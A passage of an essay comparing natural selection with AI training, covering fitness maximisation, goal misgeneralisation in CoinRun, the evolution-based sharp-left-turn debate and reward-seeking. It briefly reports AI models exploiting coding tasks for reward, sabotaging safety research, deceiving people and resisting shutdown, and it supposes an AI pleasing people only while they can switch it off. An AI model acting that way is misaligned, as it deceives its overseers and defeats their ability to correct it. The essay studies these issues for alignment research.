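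One of their examples meets this condition. Birds compete by lottery for a fixed number of nest sites. Those that get a site breed, and the rest drop out. Old and young birds are equally likely to survive the winter. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of the birds survive each winter, and the common type has 3 young. Each spring, 0.5 × (1 + 3) × 100 = 200 birds compete for the sites, so each has a 50% chance of getting one, and the population replaces itself exactly. A rare type with 4 young multiplies by 0.5 × (1 + 4) × 0.5 = 1.25 a year, so it takes over. Having more young is an advantage however crowded the lottery is, so selection maximises the number of young.

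But the birds do not reproduce any faster. Once the new type has taken over, 250 birds compete each spring, each has only a 40% chance of a site, and the population again just replaces itself. Metz and colleagues show that whenever evolution maximises a score for the types, it also minimises the quality of the environment as those types experience it.

The toxin-producing bacteria fail the condition. Toxin producers invade unprotected bacteria, unprotected bacteria invade those with only the antidote, and those with only the antidote invade toxin producers. A score ψ would have to be higher for the invader in each pair, which is impossible because the three pairs form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Selection therefore acts at every stage without maximising anything.

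The trees and bushes can be ranked, because trees win whatever the mixture of plants. Selection can therefore maximise a quantity, here height, while average fitness falls.

Biologists who study how organisms grow and reproduce often assume that selection maximises either the population's growth rate or an individual's lifetime number of offspring. Metz and colleagues found that each assumption is correct only under particular kinds of crowding. Growth rate is the right choice, for example, if crowding's only effect is to add the same risk of death for every individual. They then modelled a species that breeds faster if it matures later, and tried six assumptions about which part of its life crowding affects. The predicted relationship between adult mortality and age at maturity differed radically across the six assumptions. The version of the paper published in 2008 concludes that a pure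 optimisation approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is particularly simple.

### Four kinds of fitness maximisation

When biologists claim that selection maximises fitness, they may be talking about the average of a population or about each individual, and about where evolution stops or which way it is heading. Birch separates the four resulting claims:

| | When the population has reached a stable state | While the population is changing |
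|---|---|---|
| Average fitness | It is at a maximum | Selection reliably raises it |
| Individual fitness | Every organism has the feasible traits that maximise its own fitness | Selection reliably moves the population towards that state |

The trees contradict both claims about average fitness, but they fit the claims about individuals. In a forest where *t* is 1, a tree leaves 5 seedlings and a bush would leave only 3, so each plant is doing the best it can given what its neighbours do. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it can leave everyone worse off than before.

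One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which is severe. Suppose that 80% of children with no copies survive, 100% of those with one copy, and 20% of those with two. With random mating, the population settles when 20% of all copies are the sickle-cell version. Average survival is then 84%, the highest that a stable population can reach with this gene. But only 32% of children are born with one copy, while 64% have none and 4% have two. If everyone in one generation had exactly one copy, half of their children would have none or two, and average survival would fall from 100% to 75%.

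Selection reliably raises average fitness only in simple models, with a single gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness and the population stops far from any peak. This happens because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, and a gene that helped a parent may do harm in a different combination. The claims about individuals also fail in cycles like that of the toxin-producing bacteria, where each type beats the last but the population gets no closer to an optimum.

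One response is that such failures are temporary. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before it reaches the end of the line. For instance, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would end the sickle-cell compromise. Birch accepts that this can happen, but only if the right mutations arise and the environment stays the same for long enough, and theory alone cannot establish either condition.

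Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a maximisation principle that applies to all of evolution. It would be better to find the conditions under which selection maximises a particular kind of fitness and then check whether they held while a given trait evolved. If an animal's behaviour is close to the best possible, biologists could also infer that those conditions probably held in its past, and then test that hypothesis.

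### Organisms as maximisers of inclusive fitness

Biologists who study behaviour usually treat an animal as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that this gives "fitness" a second role, as a goal that explains how the parts of an organism fit together, in addition to measuring how populations change.

The biologist Alan Grafen's Formal Darwinism project tries to justify this practice mathematically. Grafen proved several links between changes in gene frequencies and the choice of the best option from a set of possible traits. Every organism has the best option if and only if there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on and no possible alternative would spread. If all organisms are equally far from the best option, a better alternative would spread if it appeared. If they differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes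 according to how closely the gene is associated with fitness. The proofs assume that there are no mutations, that all organisms face the same problem, and that an option's value does not depend on how common it is. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise.

Birch objects that these links do not show that evolution leads to the best option. They all hold for the sickle-cell gene, yet the stable population contains many people without the best combination of gene variants, and a population in which everyone has it is unstable. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that the links would still hold in a world where genetics constantly prevented the best traits from taking over. They think that Grafen's proofs do not justify assuming fitness maximisation, but that research based on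 the assumption could justify it by continuing to make successful predictions. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, covers fluctuating populations and environments but does not give an explicit result about maximisation.

Grafen has more recently defended inclusive fitness on practical grounds. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) concede that other quantities, such as the number of offspring, accurately predict changes in gene frequencies in a wider range of models. They adopt Birch's own suggestion that inclusive fitness is still useful for organising research, and argue that studying social behaviour would be almost impossible without it. In *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* (2021), they found inclusive fitness maximisation in models where other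 researchers had looked for it and not found it, after reinterpreting the definition and assuming that individuals could mix behaviours at random.

Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping a relative if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains and *r* is how closely they are related. If a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, *rb* − *c* is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. For a half-sister, *r* is 0.25 and the result is −0.25, so selection would not favour helping. Biologists have used the rule to make many successful predictions about animal societies.

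Fromhage and colleagues argue that inclusive fitness fails because it ignores the help an animal receives, and propose "folk inclusive fitness", which includes it. In one of their examples, a pair raises two young if one partner breeds and the other helps. If the calculation removes everything that depends on other animals, the breeder's own young don't count towards its fitness, and helping always looks better than breeding. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, agree that this result is wrong but attribute it to a misreading of Hamilton. The correct calculation removes only the effects of partners that behave differently from the population average, so help that every breeder normally gets still counts. They call the idea that organisms seem designed to maximise inclusive fitness an "incredibly useful approximation", which is a weaker claim than saying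 that selection always produces organisms that maximise it.

### One objective, many or none

Evolution has a single objective in the sense that one number, fitness, determines which types are expected to spread. This is true in every case, even when strains replace one another in a cycle, as the toxin-producing bacteria do. The number of objectives in this sense therefore cannot explain why some evolved organisms are robust and others are fragile.

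A population can also have a single objective in a more informative sense, if one ranking of types holds for as long as conditions stay the same. The birds competing for nest sites are an example, and Lenski's bacteria come close, although some can also live on leftovers. These are the cases to compare with a machine trained on one reward. Even here, the objective is broader than a breeder's record of milk or eggs, because a bacterium with any defect that seriously harms it in the flask leaves fewer descendants. The objective omits only traits that make no difference in the flask, such as the ability to grow in the cold.

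Evolution has many objectives if one counts everything that contributes to fitness. An animal may need to resist disease, escape predators and find a mate, and its surroundings determine how much each matters. This is closer to maximising a combined score than to keeping several scores separate, because unusually good resistance to disease can make up for a slightly higher risk of being caught by a predator. The objectives can also change over time, as they did for the peppered moths and for the simulated networks whose goals switched. Where types beat each other in a cycle, selection has no lasting objective.

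Comparing species makes it less clear what natural selection optimises. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life than humans do, so which organisms count as evolution's successes depends on whether one measures numbers, biomass or energy. Counting an animal's drives doesn't settle the question either, because selection for a single outcome, such as raising more young, can produce several drives.

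## What training can be said to optimise

Unlike natural selection, neural network training has a written objective, the loss or the reward. This doesn't settle what training optimises, because people use "objective" for at least four different things, and developers can get one of them right while another goes wrong.

### Four meanings of "the objective"

Suppose a bank trains a language model to answer customers' questions and wants its advice to be accurate. The written objective is the number that the training program is designed to raise, such as the average customer rating. Training reinforces whatever the model was doing when it earned high ratings, which might include giving correct answers, apologising warmly and agreeing with people. The trained model's goal becomes clearer in new situations. If a customer demands a refund that the bank does not owe, a model that learned to be accurate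 will refuse, while one that learned to please people will agree to pay.

When the head teacher counted only maths, the written objective didn't match what the school needed. A trained system can pursue the wrong goal even when its developers have written exactly the right reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Pursuing a goal in this sense does not imply having desires. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new conditions, perhaps after a little tuning. When they turned one agent's view of its surroundings upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which was a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

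### A coin that moved

CoinRun, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

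| Meaning of "objective" | In CoinRun |
|---|---|
| What the developers want | Collect the coin, wherever it is |
| Written reward | 10 points for the coin, 0 for everything else |
| Behaviour that training reinforced | Running and jumping to the right until the character touches the coin |
| Goal the trained agent pursues | Reach the right-hand end |

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that randomly moved right, right and up, or right and down got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from dodging monsters. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

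One reward even produced two different goals inside the same agent. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In levels built with an end wall that the character could walk through, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had always been. The actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

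The remedy was more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find it wherever it was placed. A second objective might not have helped. A bonus for finishing quickly, for example, would have rewarded running to the right even more.

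Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the agent without using reward from the new levels. Their company's proprietary method compared the training levels with recordings from 50 new levels and produced two guesses about the reward, roughly "reach the right" and "get the coin". After a person chose between them, further training raised the success rate to 71.70%. Without human help, an agent that maximised the average of the two guesses reached 65.42%. Here the extra objective helped because it covered an interpretation of the reward that the original agent had missed.

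Other experiments produced the same kind of error. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze tasks, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums that each had two unknown values. The model was supposed to ask for the unknowns and then answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked for the value of 6.

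These researchers either chose training conditions that left the goal ambiguous or searched for failures, so their results don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong. The results do show that a correct reward isn't enough to ensure that a system learns the intended goal.

### The argument from evolution

Long before these experiments, writers on AI risk made a similar point about people:

1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness.
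2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. They use contraception, for example.
3. So an AI need not pursue the objective that its developers train it on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison in an early essay on the website Read the Sequences, where he asked why selection for gene copies created brains that would invent condoms. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he concluded that even training a system hard on an exact objective does not make it represent that objective internally and keep pursuing it when conditions change.

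Nate Soares developed the argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about fitness. Their descendants became able to, but did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness. Soares expects something similar from AI and calls it a sharp left turn. At some point, he argues, a system will become able to master fields far beyond its training, but the good behaviour it showed in training will not carry over.

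*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses the example of food. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people were pursuing and what helped them became a big one once they could make Oreos and Doritos.

Kaj Sotala disputes both premises in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Whether or not fitness was ever the target, Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of people abandoning what evolution selected for. People limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide, which anthropologists recorded in 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia. Foragers, for whom extra children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala infers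 that evolution gave people several desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and a way of weighing these against other desires according to circumstances. Modern people still have these desires and this way of weighing them. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

On this reading, evolution is weak evidence for optimism. Selection for caring about offspring produced people who still care about their offspring, even though their abilities have grown enormously. Sotala thinks that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their offspring than like optimising them for fitness.

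The survey supports the claim that the desire for children persists, but birth rates in many countries have fallen below replacement level. Sotala considers this less important than the fact that most people still want children, and notes that the fall is recent. Someone who cares about the number of descendants would reasonably disagree. Whether people have stayed "aligned" therefore depends on whether the standard is the drives that selection favoured or the reproduction those drives used to cause.

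### May diverge, or will diverge drastically

In a discussion beneath the essay, Sotala accepted a weak conclusion that people draw from evolution, which is that a drive keeps operating regardless of its original purpose, so a system trained to pursue a goal in one context may not pursue it in another. Sotala rejected the stronger conclusion that we have good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its training goal that it becomes practically unrecognisable, because people still mostly do what selection favoured, in somewhat different proportions.

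A commenter replied that the weak conclusion is alarming enough. Some drives, such as the one that makes people blink, specify a behaviour, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. These abstract drives can lead to completely new actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could have tried to eradicate a disease. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people learned to make vaccines in bulk, set up international organisations and eliminated smallpox. The drives behind this were old, though an observer might have thought a new one had appeared. Similarly, an AI might please people only because they can switch it off, and act very differently once they can't.

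Sotala answered that an ancient audience would have understood a story about heroes who destroyed a disease, and might have cheered. If an AI's goals carried over to new situations in that way, people would generally be happy with the result.

The commenter's example shows that a system's actions in training may reveal little about its later actions. It doesn't show that those later actions will be bad, which depends on the system's underlying drives. If an AI's drives are close to what its developers intended, new abilities let it serve people in new ways. If its drives merely coincided with good behaviour in training, as moving right coincided with finding the coin in CoinRun, new abilities could make matters worse. CoinRun confirms that a machine's behaviour in training may reveal little about its later behaviour. To conclude that the later behaviour will be bad, we also need evidence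 about which drives training usually produces, and a single species cannot provide much.

Soares has a separate argument for the strong conclusion. Accurate thinking has a simple logical structure, so many kinds of training teach the same lessons about it, and capable systems should converge on it. Nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones their developers prefer. The argument uses evolution only as an illustration.

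In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith gives a reason developers may do better than evolution did. Selection could not make early humans care about inclusive fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and probably acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers train them to be honest and helpful. Having a concept makes training more likely to build a goal around it, though Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives are strange, and above all wants them to reject opportunities to seize power, even if their other motives are imperfect.

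### Whether the comparison holds at all

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the whole comparison. Evolution slowly adjusts genes, while each brain learns from scratch over a lifetime. If a brain makes two adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution takes one step. In most species, nearly everything an animal learned is lost when it dies, but human culture lets people pass on what they learn. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of it reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

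Pope sees this as the cause of humanity's sudden leap. AI developers have no reason to copy the arrangement, since it would mean training a model for billions of steps and then deleting what it learned. They put most of their computing power into training one large model directly. Pope accepts that AI could still progress very quickly, for instance by helping with AI research or by improving its own training data, and considers the second riskier for a system's values. But neither process would have to follow the course of human evolution.

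Pope also denies that contraception is an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. Modern people have learned from modern surroundings since birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one model before and after its release.

This objection is good where behaviour is learned, as most decisions about contraception presumably are, but it is weaker for innate tendencies. A newborn's liking for sweetness evolved under ancient conditions and now operates where sweet food is abundant, which resembles a trained system operating in a new environment. The differences Pope describes make evolution a poor basis for estimating how far or how suddenly an AI's goals will diverge. Divergence is still possible, though, and CoinRun is better evidence of that than evolution is.

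### Does it matter whether the objective is single or constant?

Since evolution may not have a single, lasting objective, the positions in this debate can be sorted by whether they need one:

| Position | Needs a single objective | Needs a constant objective |
|---|---|---|
| A system's goals may diverge from its training objective | No | No |
| An AI's goals will diverge drastically, because humans' did | Yes | Yes |
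| An AI trained on one explicit goal should keep to it better than humans did | Yes | Yes |
| Evolution is too unlike training to be a guide | No | No |

Sotala argues that the strong conclusion holds only if evolution consistently optimised for one coherent thing. If it favoured many things at different times, people's varied behaviour could reflect that variety rather than a departure from an original goal.

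The commenter didn't think constancy mattered. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned by playing against other versions of itself, so a tactic that won early in training might stop winning once its opponents improved. Sotala replied that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas the toxin-producing bacteria were like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. This reply doesn't refute the commenter's argument, which requires only that training can produce abstract drives.

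Sotala's optimism is more open to challenge, because it assumes that developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the start and that this would make the AI's goals more reliable. The CoinRun agents were trained on a single, explicit and constant reward, and they still learned to pursue something else.

A constant reward can also mislead an agent because the agent changes its surroundings as it becomes more skilled. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became competent, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop more slowly. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent cut down every one.

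### Whether trained systems pursue reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the training process uses reward to change an agent, and that the agent need not want reward. His argument counts against describing the CoinRun agent as trying to get reward but mistaken about where to find it.

In the REINFORCE method, for example, the return only sets how strongly the program reinforces an action that the agent has already taken. The update rule does not require the agent to think about the return or value it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computations led to that behaviour, and those probably concerned rubbish and bins. The robot might later discover that it could press the button itself and still have no inclination to do so. Turner allows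 that an agent could come to care about reward, but thinks the claim that it does needs evidence and does not follow from the training method. The argument applies whether there is one reward or several, and whether the rewards stay constant or change.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fits Turner's account well. It learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order while accompanied by a bot that knew the order. They replaced the bot with one that always went the wrong way. The agent had learned to follow the bot, so it followed the new one and kept losing points, even though its input included the rewards it was receiving.

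That agent was much simpler than a modern language model, which has learned from text about how developers train such models and may be able to reason about its own reward. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model exploited its coding tasks just as a reward-seeker would, but it also tried to sabotage safety research in tests where doing so earned no reward, so a desire for reward cannot fully explain its behaviour. Describing the exploits as acceptable during training mostly prevented the wider misbehaviour. Similar rewards and exploits therefore led to different goals, depending on how the training presented the exploits.

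Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models forfeited many points, but the scores appeared only in the prompt and did not change the models' parameters. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether training can create a desire for reward.

Carlsmith thinks that models that have recently deceived people or resisted being shut down mostly did so for recognisable reasons. Some were trying to be helpful or harmless, some were playing a character, and some were trying to finish the task. Others may have acquired a drive for power or survival. These motives are often hard to distinguish from reward-seeking. A model may cheat on a coding test to get the reward, to pass the test or to end a tedious task, and all three motives would produce the same cheating. Reward-seeking is most plausible where training has repeatedly rewarded a model for exploits that defeat the purpose of the task.

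### Falling short of the written objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise a related belief, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. It holds that training produces a model that achieves the best possible value of its objective in the conditions where people will use it. They give three reasons why training falls short of this. The network may be too small or too simple to represent the best solution (approximation error). Its training data are only a sample of the inputs it will receive (estimation error). And training stops before it finds the best parameters even for that sample (optimisation error).

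Suppose the best conceivable medical classifier would be wrong on 2% of new patients, and the best one that a particular network could represent would be wrong on 3%. The network would be wrong on 6% with the settings that best fit the hospital's records, and on 7% with the settings that training finds. The trained network's error rate is therefore 5 percentage points above the best conceivable, with 1 point from approximation, 3 from estimation and 1 from optimisation.

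Optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early can produce a network that does better on new patients than the one that best fits the old records. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three errors can be negative. Their conclusion that real models fall short still holds, with one objective or many, because the total error cannot be negative and is zero only if the network matches the best conceivable one.

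They consider estimation error the most serious because it changes what the network learns. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" worked as well as "get the coin" on the sampled levels. A system can also change the conditions it will face, as when a recommendation service alters what its users like.

However, a system can fall short of its objective without pursuing a different one. A classifier that misdiagnoses 7% of patients may just be making mistakes, whereas a CoinRun agent can score almost perfectly in training and still have learned to head for the wall rather than the coin. Maier and colleagues argue that such gaps, together with badly specified objectives, will lead to loss of control if developers keep optimising general-purpose systems, and they call for a limit on optimisation. Their argument holds only if the gaps are of a kind that strong optimisation makes much worse. They think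 this is the likely default but do not measure it in any system, and they say nobody can tell in advance at what point optimisation becomes dangerous.

### Counting the objectives in a training pipeline

Even the CoinRun agent can be said to have one objective, two or three, depending on what one counts. The game has one reward. Langosco and colleagues' training program had three objectives, because it also gave a small bonus for unpredictable actions, to keep the agent exploring, and trained the critic to predict reward accurately. The finished agent had two, because its actor and critic had different goals.

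Developers train current language models in stages, starting with predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. Lowering this single loss takes different skills for a recipe, a proof and a quarrel in a novel. Developers next train the model to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning with several signals, such as scores from reward models, users' ratings, automatic checks on computer code and a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Some also use written principles, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model revises text in the light of the principles and developers then train it on the result.

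| What one looks at | How many objectives |
|---|---|
| A single training step | Usually one, since the program adds the signals into one number |
| One stage of training | Several, if each signal counts separately |
| The whole pipeline | A sequence, in which later stages can weaken what earlier ones taught |
| The written principles | As many as the developers list, though each matters only where it changes the training data or the scores |
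| The trained model's behaviour | Unknown, and possibly different in different contexts |

Adding the signals discards information. Suppose one response earns 7 for helpfulness and 1 for working code, and loses 2 for departing from the earlier model. Another earns 9 and 2 and loses 5 on the same measures. Both total 6, so a method like REINFORCE reinforces them equally, although the developers recorded three separate scores for each. The same total can also reinforce different habits, depending on which responses the model happened to try.

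The order of the training stages also matters. A model trained first to predict text and then to be helpful may differ from one trained on the sum of both objectives throughout, because the second stage starts from whatever the first produced. A list of training signals also does not show how many goals the model ended up with. General tests alone would have missed the misaligned goal in Dubiński and colleagues' models.
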